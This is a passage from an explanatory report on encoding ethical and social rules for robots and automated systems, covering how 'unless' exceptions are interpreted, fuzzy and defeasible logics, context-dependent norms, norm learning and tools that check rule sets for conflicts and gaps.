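The word "unless" leaves open what happens when the exception applies. Troquard and colleagues consider the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome", which commits the speaker only to what happens if Ana is not in Rome. Many people would infer that she does not attend if she is in Rome, but the speaker could add, without contradiction, that she may still join remotely from there. Likewise, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" does not specify what the robot should do if the user is undressed. That instruction has to be added with "in which case", or "then" in the formal notation.

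When a rule has two exceptions, the second "unless" can be read in two ways. In the chained reading, it is an exception to the first exception, so the robot considers it only if the first one holds. In the last-exception reading, it is an exception to everything before it, so the last exception that holds decides the response, whether or not the earlier ones hold. In logical notation, the two readings differ only in where the brackets go.

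The problem doesn't show in the curtain rule, where the two readings could differ only for a user who is dressed and highly distressed. On the chained reading, the robot never reaches the second exception, so it follows the default and opens the curtains. On the last-exception reading, the second exception applies, and the robot also opens them. The table above is therefore correct on either reading, but only because the default and the second exception happen to require the same action.

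In other rules the choice matters a great deal. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes a robot that supervises exercise for patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. One of its rules for training sessions, rewritten in much the same notation as the curtain rule, is:

```
when ExerciseStopped then ShowNextExercise after 1 minute
    unless tooFewRepetitions then EncouragePatient
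    unless alreadyEncouraged then AskForInputOnScreen
    unless hurtByExercise then SuspendSession and AlertNurse
```

Suppose a patient finishes every repetition, needs no encouragement and then stops with severe knee pain. Only the third exception holds. On the chained reading, the robot waits a minute and shows her the next exercise, while on the last-exception reading, it suspends the session and alerts the nurse. The readings give different results in four of the eight possible combinations of the three exceptions.

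| The patient has stopped and... | Chained reading | Last-exception reading |
|---|---|---|
| finished without encouragement, and is in pain | Show the next exercise | Suspend and alert the nurse |
| fell short, has had no encouragement, and is in pain | Encourage the patient | Suspend and alert the nurse |
| finished after encouragement, and is in pain | Show the next exercise | Suspend and alert the nurse |
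| finished after encouragement, and feels fine | Show the next exercise | Ask for input on the screen |

The paper's prose gives the last exception priority over the others, but its code follows the chained reading. The chain is partly deliberate, because the researchers want the robot to encourage a patient before it checks for physical problems, so that it can tell a lack of motivation from an injury. They leave severe problems to the robot's main control program. This is reasonable for a patient who has only slowed down, but it does not help the patient with the hurting knee, who has to fall short on the next exercise and sit through some encouragement before the robot calls anyone.

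The last-exception reading handles pain better but is wrong in the fourth row. The patient there has responded to encouragement and finished the set, so the robot should give her the next exercise, but it asks how she is doing instead. The safest fix is probably to take pain out of the chain by writing one rule for patients who stop in pain and another, with the two remaining exceptions, for everyone else. The chained reading then gives a sensible result in every case.

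Troquard and colleagues settle the meaning by translating SLEEC rules into classical logic, the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". They adopt the chained reading and mention the other bracketing as a possible alternative. Let *a* stand for "the user asks", *d* for "the user is dressed" and *h* for "the user is highly distressed". Let *o* stand for an obligation to open the curtains, *n* for an obligation not to open them, and *s* for an obligation to say why. With ∧ for "and", the curtain rule becomes three statements:

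- *a* ∧ *d* → *o*
- *a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*
- *a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*

The statements no longer contain "unless", and each lists all its conditions, so standard reasoning software can work out what the robot is obliged to do. If a user who is undressed and calm makes a request, the statements imply *n* and *s* but not *o*.

The logical translation of a rule can grow with the square of the rule's length, because each statement repeats the conditions of the earlier ones. Troquard and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a set of rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every set. That matters little for a care robot with a few dozen rules. A more practical weakness is that classical logic treats *o* and *n* as unrelated statements. Unless an engineer adds that they cannot both hold, the software will accept one rule that requires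 the robot to open the curtains and another that requires it to keep them closed.

Calinescu and colleagues instead let the "outermost" exception that holds determine the response, which appears to be the last-exception reading. Two teams could therefore give the same English-looking rule to different tools and get robots that behave differently. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, avoid "unless". In their version, if the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains; else, if the user is not highly distressed, it keeps them closed; else it opens them. This is the chained reading, with the order of the checks made explicit.

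### Conditions that come in degrees

People who agree on what "unless" means must still decide when a user is "undressed" or "highly distressed". Both conditions come in degrees, but a rule requires a yes-or-no answer. Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a truth value from 0 to 1.

For clothing, each user gives every type of garment a score and sets a threshold for counting as dressed. In the paper's example the threshold is 0.8. A dress scores 1, a nightgown 0.8, trousers 0.5 and a T-shirt 0.4. A T-shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so the user is dressed, while trousers alone are not enough. Additional garments of the same type add nothing. A man who is happy for the neighbours to see him shirtless can raise his score for trousers to 0.8.

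To estimate the user's distress, the robot first works out how well their age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature each fit labels such as "medium" or "high". A table of fuzzy rules links combinations of these labels to low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8) distress. Each rule is weighted by how well its worst-fitting condition fits. The final score is the weighted average of the distress values, and the user counts as highly distressed if the score exceeds 0.6.

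Suppose a resident fits "old", "high blood pressure" and "high temperature" completely, but her heart rate fits "medium" to degree 0.55 and "high" to degree 0.45. Two rules then apply. One has a medium heart rate among its conditions and, let us say, concludes that distress is medium, with weight 0.55. The other has a high heart rate and concludes that distress is high, with weight 0.45. Her score is:

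(0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8) / (0.55 + 0.45) = 0.635

That score is above 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even though she is undressed. Assadi and Inverardi get the same score in their own example and interpret it as high distress because, they say, the high level dominates above 0.6. For this resident, however, the medium level has more weight than the high level. When only these two levels have any weight, a user passes the threshold once the high level has more than a third of it. To require at least half, the care home would have to set the threshold at 0.65, which would keep this resident's curtains closed.

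With this method, the ethical decision therefore depends on numbers that few residents or relatives will ever examine. It also depends on what the robot measures. A calm resident with a fever and a fast pulse may score as highly distressed, while a quietly desperate one may not. Fuzzy logic is still useful here because it combines several uncertain signs in a way that people can inspect and adjust. But the robot must either open the curtains or not, so a tiny change in heart rate can reverse its decision.

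### Defeasible deontic logic

Researchers who encode legislation had to deal with exceptions long before SLEEC rules existed. One of their main tools is defeasible deontic logic, in which a stronger rule can override a weaker rule's conclusion. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses this logic to govern a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a nine-cell grid whose middle cell is normally forbidden.

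A set of laws in this logic consists of facts, rules and a list of priorities. A strict rule, written with →, has no exceptions, so it suits definitions such as *naked* → *undressed*. A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, holds unless a conflicting rule with higher priority also applies. A letter after the arrow marks the conclusion as an obligation (O) or a permission (P). In the simulation, one rule forbids the cube to be in the middle cell, but a higher-priority rule permits it when a sign is green.

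The logic can also express what the robot must do after it has broken a rule. The symbol ⊗ links duties in a chain, and each later duty takes effect only if the robot has breached the one before it. Waldner and colleagues use it to require that the cube stay out of the middle cell and that, if it gets in anyway, the arm push it out. Logicians call such a fallback a contrary-to-duty rule.

The curtain rule, without the spoken explanation, could read:

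```
r1:  asked              ⇒O  open
r2:  undressed          ⇒O  ¬open ⊗ close
r3:  asked, distressed  ⇒O  open

r2 > r1     r3 > r2
```

The first rule is the default. The second requires the robot to keep the curtains closed while the user is undressed and, if they are open anyway, to close them. The third covers a request from a highly distressed user. The last line ranks the second rule above the first and the third above the second. These rules require the same responses to a request as the truth table does, and they add a duty to repair a mistake.

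That added duty is awkward to express in SLEEC. The version of the notation in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* has a fallback for missed deadlines. For example, if the robot has not woken a patient for a meal within five minutes, it alerts a nurse. But this fallback does not cover a robot that has done something forbidden. An engineer could write a separate SLEEC rule that closes the curtains whenever they are open and the user is undressed. The robot would then open the curtains for a distressed user and promptly close them again, unless the engineer repeated the exception for distress in the new rule. The chain avoids this problem because, when the third rule overrides the second, opening the curtains is not a breach and so creates no duty to close them.

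SLEEC notation also differs from defeasible deontic logic in having no operator for "may". A SLEEC rule can require an action, forbid it or leave it unmentioned. In defeasible deontic logic, a care home could permit the robot to open the curtains at night when the user is undressed and the lights are off, and give that permission priority over the second rule. If nobody had asked, the robot could then open them to air the room, but would not have to.

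Priorities also remove the ambiguity of stacked exceptions, because whoever writes the rules has to state which rule overrides which. If they forget, the standard version of the logic draws neither of the conflicting conclusions. This leaves the robot without an instruction, which is a problem, but engineers are more likely to notice it than a tool silently picking one reading of "unless". SLEEC handles timing better, because the logic as Waldner and colleagues define it has no deadlines, and a rule like "call for help" works poorly without one.

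Lawyers would probably find a single SLEEC rule much easier to read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) states that the language has proved accessible to lawyers, ethicists and regulators. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which presents software for writing and analysing the rules, reports that four people from different disciplines tried out its improvements. This evidence is thin, and it comes from people who build tools for the language. A rule that is easy to read can also mislead, since a lawyer could approve the training rule without suspecting that it can be read another way.

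Defeasible deontic logic may suit a long body of law better than SLEEC does. Statutes often put a general rule in one section and its exceptions in others, sometimes added years later. Defeasible deontic logic can keep one rule for each provision and add an exception without changing the original, so a lawyer can check the encoding against the text clause by clause. In SLEEC, somebody has to edit the original rule to add another "unless". Troquard and colleagues consider specialised logics valuable for complex norms but think classical logic is enough for rules in the SLEEC pattern. Classical logic does seem enough for most house rules in a care home, but less so for legislation full of permissions and remedies.

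Neither notation defines what its terms mean physically. Waldner and colleagues found four ways to apply the ban on the middle cell. The ban could cover the cube's centre or its whole area, and it could apply throughout each push or only when the cube is at rest. They rescored the same 400 recorded runs of their law-abiding robot under each interpretation. The robot obeyed the rule in 97.8% of runs under the most lenient interpretation and 65.5% under the strictest. For the curtain rule, someone also has to specify how wide a gap counts as open.

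## How do a robot's rules change when its context changes?

The curtain rule produces a different result once the user is dressed, because one of its exceptions no longer applies. Writing exceptions into each rule is one of three main ways to make a robot's conduct depend on context. Engineers can also switch whole groups of rules on and off, or keep the decision procedure fixed and change the values that go into it.

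Exceptions work well when a condition affects one or two rules, but they become laborious when it affects many. If a care home wanted its robot to behave differently whenever a visitor was in the room, someone would have to add "unless a visitor is present" to every rule about speech, touch, screens and curtains, and remember to add it to each new rule.

The notation in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* avoids repetition by letting a rule carry a "scope", a label for a place, such as a hospital, or a period, such as the daytime. The robot considers a labelled rule only within its scope, while unlabelled rules apply everywhere. For example, the exercise rule for diabetes patients has the scope "training time", and another scope covers mealtime, from 12:30 to 1:00 p.m. Staff can therefore read all the mealtime rules together. But a scope can only turn a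 rule on or off, so a rule that needs a small change at mealtimes needs a second version. And if the clock alone decides, the mealtime rules stop applying at 1:00 even if a patient is still eating.

The third design suits machines that choose by weighing consequences. The machine gives each outcome a value, and a change of context changes some of those values. Changing one value can affect every decision that involves that outcome, including decisions nobody had in mind when they set it. Designers therefore have far fewer rules to write, but the results are harder to foresee.

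### Guard formulas and update functions

Dennis and colleagues worked out the third design in 2021. They define a context specification as a pair, ⟨*φ*, *f*⟩. The guard formula *φ* is a logical condition that is true exactly when the context applies. The update function *f* takes the machine's ethical encoding (the values or duties it reasons with) and returns a version that suits the context.

Their simplest example is the smart home that controls the lights, with the aim of saving energy. Every ten minutes it checks them. If one is on, the home adds up the values of the state that would result from switching it off, and switches it off if the total is above zero. Having the lights off is always worth 1. Poor visibility costs 10 during the day and the evening, but nothing at night. This gives two encodings:

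- *c*₁: lights off = 1, poor visibility = −10
- *c*₂: lights off = 1, poor visibility = 0

Three context specifications connect *c*₁ and *c*₂ to the time of day. The guards "day" and "evening" both lead to *c*₁, and the guard "night" leads to *c*₂.

| Context | Encoding | Does switching off cause poor visibility? | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | *c*₁ | No | 1 | Switch off |
| Evening | *c*₁ | Yes | 1 − 10 = −9 | Leave on |
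| Night | *c*₂ | Yes | 1 + 0 = 1 | Switch off |

The home uses the same values during the day and in the evening but makes opposite decisions, because it can infer that daylight keeps a room bright without lamps. Its values change only when evening turns to night. The example has an obvious flaw, because someone who gets up at three in the morning to look for their tablets will lose the light within ten minutes. In a fuller version of the smart home, Dennis and colleagues use the guard "night and awake", under which being able to see has value again.

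The fuller version starts from a default model, and each context lists only its differences from that model. It can replace a value, change who benefits from an outcome or suffers from it, add a goal, or add a background fact such as "people can see". The software then repeats a cycle:

1. **Perceive.** It takes in new facts from the sensors and drops any that the sensors no longer report.
2. **Infer.** It derives further beliefs from those facts.
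3. **Update.** It returns to the default model and applies the update function of every context whose guard is true.
4. **Judge.** An ethical reasoner works out which actions are permissible under the updated model.
5. **Act.** The software carries out one of the permissible actions, or does nothing if there are none.

The return to the default model matters because contexts can add goals and facts but can't remove them. Without the reset, a goal from yesterday evening would still influence decisions this morning. The cycle guarantees that the reasoner has approved every action the home takes except doing nothing, which can get people killed during a fire.

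### Overlapping contexts

Several guards can be true at once, and their updates may disagree. Dennis and colleagues therefore require a set of context specifications to be consistent, which means that if two guards can both be true and both updates set the value of the same outcome, they must set it to the same number. Two such updates must also agree if they both set whether an outcome is good or bad for a particular person. If the set is consistent, the software can apply the updates in any order and get the same values.

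Suppose the dressing robot worked this way, with the context "undressed" giving open curtains a value of −10 and "user asks in great distress" giving them +10. A user can be both undressed and highly distressed, so the set fails the consistency test. An engineer could fix this by narrowing the first context to "undressed and not highly distressed", but that puts the exception back into the condition, much as a SLEEC rule does with "unless".

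The test is useful because it finds such clashes before the robot encounters them. Ten contexts make 45 pairs, which software can compare quickly. The test does not determine which value should take precedence. The general definition includes "some conflict resolution strategy" without specifying one, and Dennis and colleagues list conflicting contexts among the problems they leave open. The test also does not check goals. If one context added the goal of waking a resident for breakfast and another added the goal of letting her sleep, the set would still count as consistent.

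### The smart home, with two ethical theories

Dennis and colleagues tried the design on a simulated family home that can turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate everyone. Its contexts include day, night with people awake, fire, noisy children, and a parent who wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. Leaving the house normally carries a small penalty, which drops to zero during a fire. When the parent is busy with either activity, keeping the children quiet has a positive value, and the children are quiet while they play a game.

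In the utilitarian version, the home picks the action with the highest total value. On an ordinary day it does nothing, and in the evening it turns on the lights. It turns on the console when the children are noisy and the parent wants to watch television or wrap presents. In a fire it evacuates the house, whatever else is going on.

The other version uses Immanuel Kant's principle that one must not use a person merely as a means. The software treats someone as a means if an action affects them on the way to its goal, and as an end if the goal itself benefits them. An action is acceptable only if everyone who is a means is also an end. This home turns on the console so that the parent can wrap presents, because the presents are for the children. It won't turn it on so that the parent can watch television, even in the evening, when playing does the children good, because their enjoyment isn't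 the goal of the action. Many parents would find that too strict, but it shows that the same contexts can produce different conduct under different ethical theories.

The Kantian principle can only rule actions out. On a quiet evening it forbids neither turning on the lights nor evacuating the house, so a system using it alone would be as likely to do one as the other. Dennis and colleagues had the utilitarian reasoner choose among the actions the Kantian one allowed.

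They then used model checking to test a safety property on both versions:

□(B(*fire*) → ◇D(*evacuate*))

B means that the software believes something, and D means that it has attempted an action. The property requires that whenever the home believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate. The checker went through every combination of contexts and every sequence of changes between them, including a fire that breaks out while a parent is wrapping presents and the children are shouting. The checker proved the property for both versions. The smart home that followed the doctrine of double effect had failed in this kind of emergency.

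The proof starts from what the home believes, so a home with a dead smoke detector satisfies the property because it never believes there is a fire. The main practical benefit is probably that a family can rerun the check after changing the values. If a parent makes the home stricter about screen time and accidentally makes it ignore fires, the check will reveal the mistake, so the family doesn't have to discover it during a fire.

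### Rules delivered by location

A smart home infers its context from its sensors, but a drone cannot detect the edge of a restricted airspace, so someone has to send it the boundary along with the rule. In the EU, each member state defines geographical zones that limit or exclude drones. The law requires states to publish these zones, with their periods of validity, in a common digital format, as EUROCAE's *Technical Specification for Geographical Zones and U-Space data provision and exchange* (2024) sets out. EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation equipment, also develops this format.

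The European standard for drones that read these files appeared in March 2026. In its December 2020 draft, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*, the drone or its control station receives each zone's outline, lower and upper limits, and the times when it applies. The data may also show that the pilot must notify an authority or get its permission. The system warns the pilot by sound, light, vibration or an on-screen message when the drone is about to cross into a zone. It also warns when the drone's current position will soon become off limits. The draft makes geofencing, which automatically turns the drone away, optional.

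Where zones overlap, the strictest restriction applies. This is a simple answer to the problem that Dennis and colleagues left open, and it works because a drone can nearly always obey a ban by staying away. It would not work for the curtains, because keeping them closed can do as much harm as opening them.

The pilot has to update the data before the flight, and the system shows when they were last updated. The draft assumes that no update is necessary in the air, so the drone's data would not include a zone that an authority created after take-off. If no zone data are available for the drone's location, the draft requires a message saying so, and the pilot then decides whether to fly. A pilot with permission to enter a zone can switch off its alarm for that flight, and the system logs this.

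Many states have not published the data in usable form. DroneTrake, a platform for professional drone operators, looked at about thirty European countries and last checked its results on 7 September 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *Just eleven European countries publish UAS geo zone information in correct format* reports that eleven countries offer a file that others may build into their products, four publish a file but restrict its use, and fourteen publish none. Anyone can download Finland's file, which contains 731 zones, and Switzerland updates its file daily. Italy keeps its zones in three systems, none of which offers a file that a drone manufacturer can simply download. A common European map from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, covers only Ireland and Spain and is not yet meant for planning flights.

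The drone maker DJI describes the national maps more favorably, referring in its announcement to their "full availability". Since January 2026, its drones with an EU class label have relied only on official zone data, and DJI has removed its own older maps, according to Unmanned Airspace. DJI and DroneTrake may be using different tests, since DroneTrake counted only files in the agreed format with terms that allow reuse. But if a national file does have gaps, the zone data on a drone that relies only on that file will have the same gaps.

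Roads need something similar, partly because traffic laws differ between countries. An ISO committee is developing a system called METR ("management of electronic traffic regulations"). Ordinary navigation systems show speed limits for information only, and the driver remains responsible for reading the signs. ISO/TC 204's *METR* explains that automated vehicles need rules they can rely on, and lists pavement delivery robots among the intended users. Governments and road authorities would make the rules, and distributors would send each vehicle the ones for its type and location.

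ISO/TC 204's workshop notes from early 2022, in *24315-1 METR ConOps*, distinguish two kinds of time limit. Each rule has its own period of validity, such as the hours of a parking ban. Each downloaded batch of rules has an expiry time, before which the vehicle must request a fresh copy. A police officer who closes a road can't wait for the next download, so local transmitters would broadcast such ad hoc rules to nearby vehicles. Some rules also depend on conditions, such as "workers are present" or "it is raining". The notes suggest that such a rule may have to name the official source that decides whether the condition holds, such as a national weather service for rain.

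The notes assume that an automated driving system will stop working when its rules expire, although each manufacturer would set its own exact policy. A driver could download rules before a long journey, and the committee expects that, in the near future, a human can take over if the rules expire. Vehicles without human controls are a harder case, and the notes advise making sure that their rules don't expire while they are parked. A delivery robot that lost its connection for long enough would presumably have to stop, since it could not reach a remote operator either.

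Electronic rules can also conflict with the signs on the street. Iteris' *METR discrepancy report* describes how a vehicle that detects a conflict under METR could send a report with a picture so that someone can investigate. Much of the system has not been built yet. ISO published the operating concept in October 2025 as *Intelligent transport systems — Management of electronic traffic regulations (METR) — Part 2*, but the detailed requirements for each component, in *Part 4* of the series, were still a draft in 2026.

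### How context-specific are human norms?

Unlike drone zones and parking bans, most everyday norms have no coordinates or set hours. To follow them, a robot needs to know how much they vary from one setting to the next. Psychologists have measured this variation by showing people pictures of familiar scenes.

*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 100 people saw pictures of places and activities, such as a library, a beach and a jogging path. For each picture, they had a minute to type what one may, must or must not do there. The researchers took the seven permissions mentioned most often for each of eight scenes, 56 in all, and found that only five appeared in more than one scene. For the library, 84% of people mentioned reading, and for the jogging path, 87% mentioned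 running.

However, people don't list everything they would accept. In a second experiment, participants judged actions one at a time. They accepted 97% of the permissions that came from the scene they were shown, but also 66% of those taken from other scenes (43% for the library and 75% for the jogging path). Norms therefore overlap much more than the lists suggest.

In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) compared the ten most common answers for each of eight scenes. They found that 87.5% of the things people are supposed to do were unique to one scene, compared with only 48.8% of prohibitions. Both figures are below the 95% from the preliminary research mentioned earlier. If robots' settings resemble these scenes, engineers could write many prohibitions once, for all contexts, and concentrate on describing what the robot should do in each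 place.

People also judge the two types of norm at different speeds. They took about 1.09 seconds to confirm that they were supposed to do something typical of the scene, and 1.33 seconds for something typical of another scene. Prohibitions took longer, and people were no faster at confirming those typical of the scene than those typical of another. Malle and colleagues suggest that seeing a place brings its positive norms to mind at once, while people look up a prohibition only when they consider doing the prohibited thing. A robot could similarly load its duties when it enters a room and check its prohibitions when it is about to act. Engineers would then not need to list in advance everything the robot must not do in a library.

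The participants were online volunteers looking at eight quite different public scenes, so the figures might be lower for more similar scenes, such as eight kinds of restaurant. They might also differ in a private bedroom, where the dressing robot works. The experiments also do not explain how people tell one context from another. Malle and colleagues say this is "currently unknown", so engineers have no human method to copy.

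### Learning norms while working

If a robot's designers cannot foresee every setting, the robot might learn some norms during use. Sarathy and colleagues represent a learned norm with an uncertainty interval [*α*, *β*] between 0 and 1. The centre of the interval shows how far the evidence favours the norm, and its width shows how much evidence is missing. In one of their examples, the norm that one must be quiet in a library has the interval [0.9, 1], while the norm that talking is forbidden there has [0.3, 0.6].

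Each new piece of evidence updates both ends of the interval, *α* and *β*. In simplified form, the new *α* is *p*₁ times the old one plus *p*₂ times the value that the new evidence supports, and *β* is updated the same way. Suppose *p*₁ is 0.9, *p*₂ is 0.1, and a plain "yes" counts as 1 and a plain "no" as 0. A robot that knows nothing starts at [0, 1]. One "yes" moves the interval to [0.1, 1], and a "no" after that moves it to [0.09, 0.9]. With these weights, the interval is only about 0.04 wide after 30 answers. Recent answers count for more than old ones, so the robot can follow a norm that changes, but a few unusual answers in a row can mislead it.

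Sarathy and colleagues tested their full algorithm on 30 people's judgments about six actions in the library and six on the jogging path. Four actions, including running, appeared in both sets. The algorithm distinguished the two contexts, and its intervals converged on the share of people who said each action was allowed.

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) had Pepper, a humanoid robot with a camera in its head, learn which actions were allowed in different places. They drove it to ten places on a university campus, including bathrooms, classrooms and kitchens. At each place the robot filmed its surroundings, guessed what kind of place it was, and asked a person to confirm or correct the guess. It recognised four out of five places of a kind it had already seen, and correctly treated four out of five new kinds as new. It then asked up to three yes-or-no questions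 about which of six actions it could perform there. The limit was meant to avoid annoying people, but it left gaps in what Pepper learned, such as whether it could move around in the library.

A single answer was enough to set an interval to [1, 1] or [0, 0], meaning complete certainty. Pepper learned this way that it must not use its camera in a bathroom but may process the sounds there. Many people would object to a robot listening in a bathroom, and doing so might also break data protection law. The experimenter gave the answers in this study, and Ayub and Wagner did not yet have the robot act on the norms, which they left for later work. In a care home, a permission learned from one person's answer should not override the home's written policy.

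Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot that learns rules about other people's belongings from a single instruction or from examples. When it seems to have broken a rule, it revises its estimates of who owns what. The dressing robot would need something like this to tell whose cardigan is whose if two people sharing a bedroom each had a blue one.

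### Amending norms by saying so

People also change rules they have already given. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes a woman called Karli who tells an AI agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says it may tell her husband which medicines she takes. When she has children, she says it must tell them about her health conditions. She never withdraws the original ban, so the agent has to work out which parts of it still apply.

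It first needs a default for matters on which Karli has said nothing. It can assume that whatever she has not permitted is forbidden, or that whatever she has not forbidden is permitted. Olson and colleagues recommend the first assumption for sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, and the second for simple ones, such as walking or sitting. Under the first, the agent resolves conflicts as follows:

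| Karli's statements | Her example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A broad ban, then a narrower permission | No sharing of records; later, her husband may know her prescriptions | The permission becomes an exception to the ban |
| A narrow permission, then a broader ban | Her children must know her health conditions; later, no sharing of records | The ban cancels the permission |
| A broad permission and a narrower ban, in either order | Sharing records is fine; her husband must not know her prescriptions | The ban becomes an exception to the permission |
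| A permission and a ban that partly overlap, in either order | Sharing records is fine; nobody may upset her husband | The ban wins where the two overlap |

If a ban and a permission are equally broad, the later one applies. Olson and colleagues prove that the agent can never conclude that an act is both permitted and forbidden in the same context. However, the agent may still have misunderstood Karli. In the second row, she may have forgotten about her children when she issued the new ban, or she may have assumed that they were obviously an exception. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that any inference from what people say to what they believe is an estimate.

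The scheme tends to favour withholding information. If a resident tells the dressing robot not to discuss her medicines with her daughter, and a month later says it may tell her family everything, the robot still keeps the medicines from the daughter. To lift the ban, the resident has to mention both the medicines and the daughter specifically. For health information, wrongly withholding seems safer than wrongly disclosing, because the resident can correct the robot later, but the robot cannot take back what it has told someone.

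Olson and colleagues built the scheme into SocialBot, a chat agent that learns what its users like and whom it may tell. They tested it on 1,536 artificial dialogues covering the different kinds of conflict, and it gave the right answer every time. In one dialogue, a user called Plato says that he likes juice and soda. He forbids the bot to tell Socrates his preferences about drinks, then says that it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the bot declines to answer. The ban covers all drinks but applies only to Socrates, and the permission lets the bot tell anyone about juice, so the two partly overlap and the ban wins. Some people would have taken Plato's second statement as a change of mind. The researchers supplied the right answers themselves, so the perfect score shows that the software applies the scheme correctly, but not that the scheme matches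 what speakers mean.

The agent also treats "must" as "may". If Karli says it must inform her children, it can answer them but is never prompted to call them. The agent also consults only one person's norms at a time. If the resident wants her daughter kept out of the bedroom and her husband, who shares it, wants the daughter let in, the scheme has no way to weigh her wishes against his.

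## How are a rule set and a robot's design checked before use?

Carers, lawyers and engineers may each write some of a robot's rules, and rules that look sensible individually can interfere with each other. Engineers can search for such faults using only the rules, before anyone has built the robot. Once they have a design, they can also check whether it would obey the rules. Someone still has to choose which properties to check, which is partly an ethical decision.

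### Four faults in a rule set

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of fault, with examples involving a robot that dresses people and controls the curtains.

- **Conflict.** In some situation, no behaviour obeys all the rules. For example, one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a dressed user's request, and another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any request.
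- **Redundancy.** Removing a rule changes nothing. Suppose the robot must give a signal as soon as a dressed user asks for the curtains to be open, and must open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A further rule that it must open them within 30 minutes of the request adds nothing.
- **Insufficiency.** The robot can obey every rule and still cause harm. If the only rule about curtains covers requests from dressed users, a robot that exposes an undressed user breaks no rule.
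- **Over-restrictiveness.** The rules prevent something the robot needs to do. Suppose it must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It will be gone after 25 minutes at most, so it can't stay with the user for half an hour.

In the conflict above, the robot can never obey the 30-minute rule once a request has triggered it. Feng and colleagues call this a vacuous conflict. A situational conflict arises only in particular circumstances, such as two emergencies at once, and is much easier to overlook.

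A redundant rule does no harm at first, but if the care home later changes one deadline and forgets the other, the robot has two different deadlines for the same job.

To check whether a rule set is insufficient or over-restrictive, people must first list the harms the robot must not cause and the purposes it must be able to achieve. If a harm is missing from the list, the tools will not check for it.

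### Comparing pairs or testing the whole set

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) explains how the SLEEC-TK toolkit checks pairs of rules for conflicts. The toolkit translates each rule into a timed process, which describes every sequence of events and clock ticks that the rule allows. A model checker then runs two of these processes side by side. If they reach a point where one rule's deadline has arrived and the other rule forbids the required action, neither the action nor another clock tick is possible, and the tool reports a conflict.

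One example is a firefighting drone. If its battery is nearly empty and the air is cooler than 25°C, which suggests there is no fire nearby, it must fly home within a minute. Another rule forbids it to fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm, because its operators may be standing at the home location. The model checker found a run in which the battery runs low at 20°C and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. The first rule then requires the drone to fly home within the next 47 seconds, but the second forbids it for five minutes, so the drone cannot obey both.

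SLEEC-TK also reports some conflicts that a person might not see as conflicts. Suppose that, in the same circumstances, one rule requires the drone to go home and another requires it to sound its alarm. Most people would conclude that it should do both. In this translation, though, a rule that mentions both actions but currently requires only one blocks the other action until the drone has done the required one. If both rules mention both actions, each can therefore block the action the other requires.

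Feng and colleagues' tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole rule set into logic and uses a solver to search for a run with certain features. These features differ for each kind of fault.

| Fault | Question for the solver | Answer that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Can a run trigger this rule and obey every rule? | No |
| Situational conflict | Can the robot reach a point, with no rule broken yet, from which it must break one? | Yes |
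| Redundancy | Can a run break this rule and obey all the others? | No |
| Insufficiency | Can a run obey every rule and still include the listed harm? | Yes |
| Over-restrictiveness | Can a run obey every rule and achieve the listed purpose? | No |

The solver supports a "yes" answer with an example run and a "no" answer with a proof, which the tool uses to highlight the clauses responsible. Situational conflicts are the hardest to find because the solver has to rule out every possible continuation. Feng and colleagues simplify the search by looking for a required response that other rules already block. Their method misses conflicts without a blocked response, so finding no conflict does not prove that none exists.

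Testing the whole set finds faults that don't appear in any pair of rules. In the redundancy example above, the two rules about the signal make the 30-minute rule redundant only in combination. However, experts who used SLEEC-TK liked checking rules in pairs, because dealing with a large set at once can be overwhelming.

Checking rules in pairs also keeps each check small. Getir Yaman and colleagues' dressing example has 21 rules, which make 210 pairs, but only 49 pairs shared any events, and the tool could skip the rest. Checking the 49 took less than 40 minutes on a server. Long deadlines slow the method down, since every tick of the clock adds states to search. With all the deadlines eight times longer, the redundancy check did not finish within six hours. LEGOS-SLEEC took less than a minute on a laptop for each rule set it was tested on.

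*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts between rules before checking whether the rules are insufficient or over-restrictive. No run obeys all the rules in a situation where they conflict, so the solver cannot find a rule-abiding run in which harm occurs there, and the most troublesome situations would look safe.

Researchers are still developing these tools. *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) presents a tool for managing SLEEC rules within FRET, an existing tool for writing and formalising requirements. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) gives a tutorial on the whole process for a dressing robot, from collecting the rules to checking the design.

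### What the checks found

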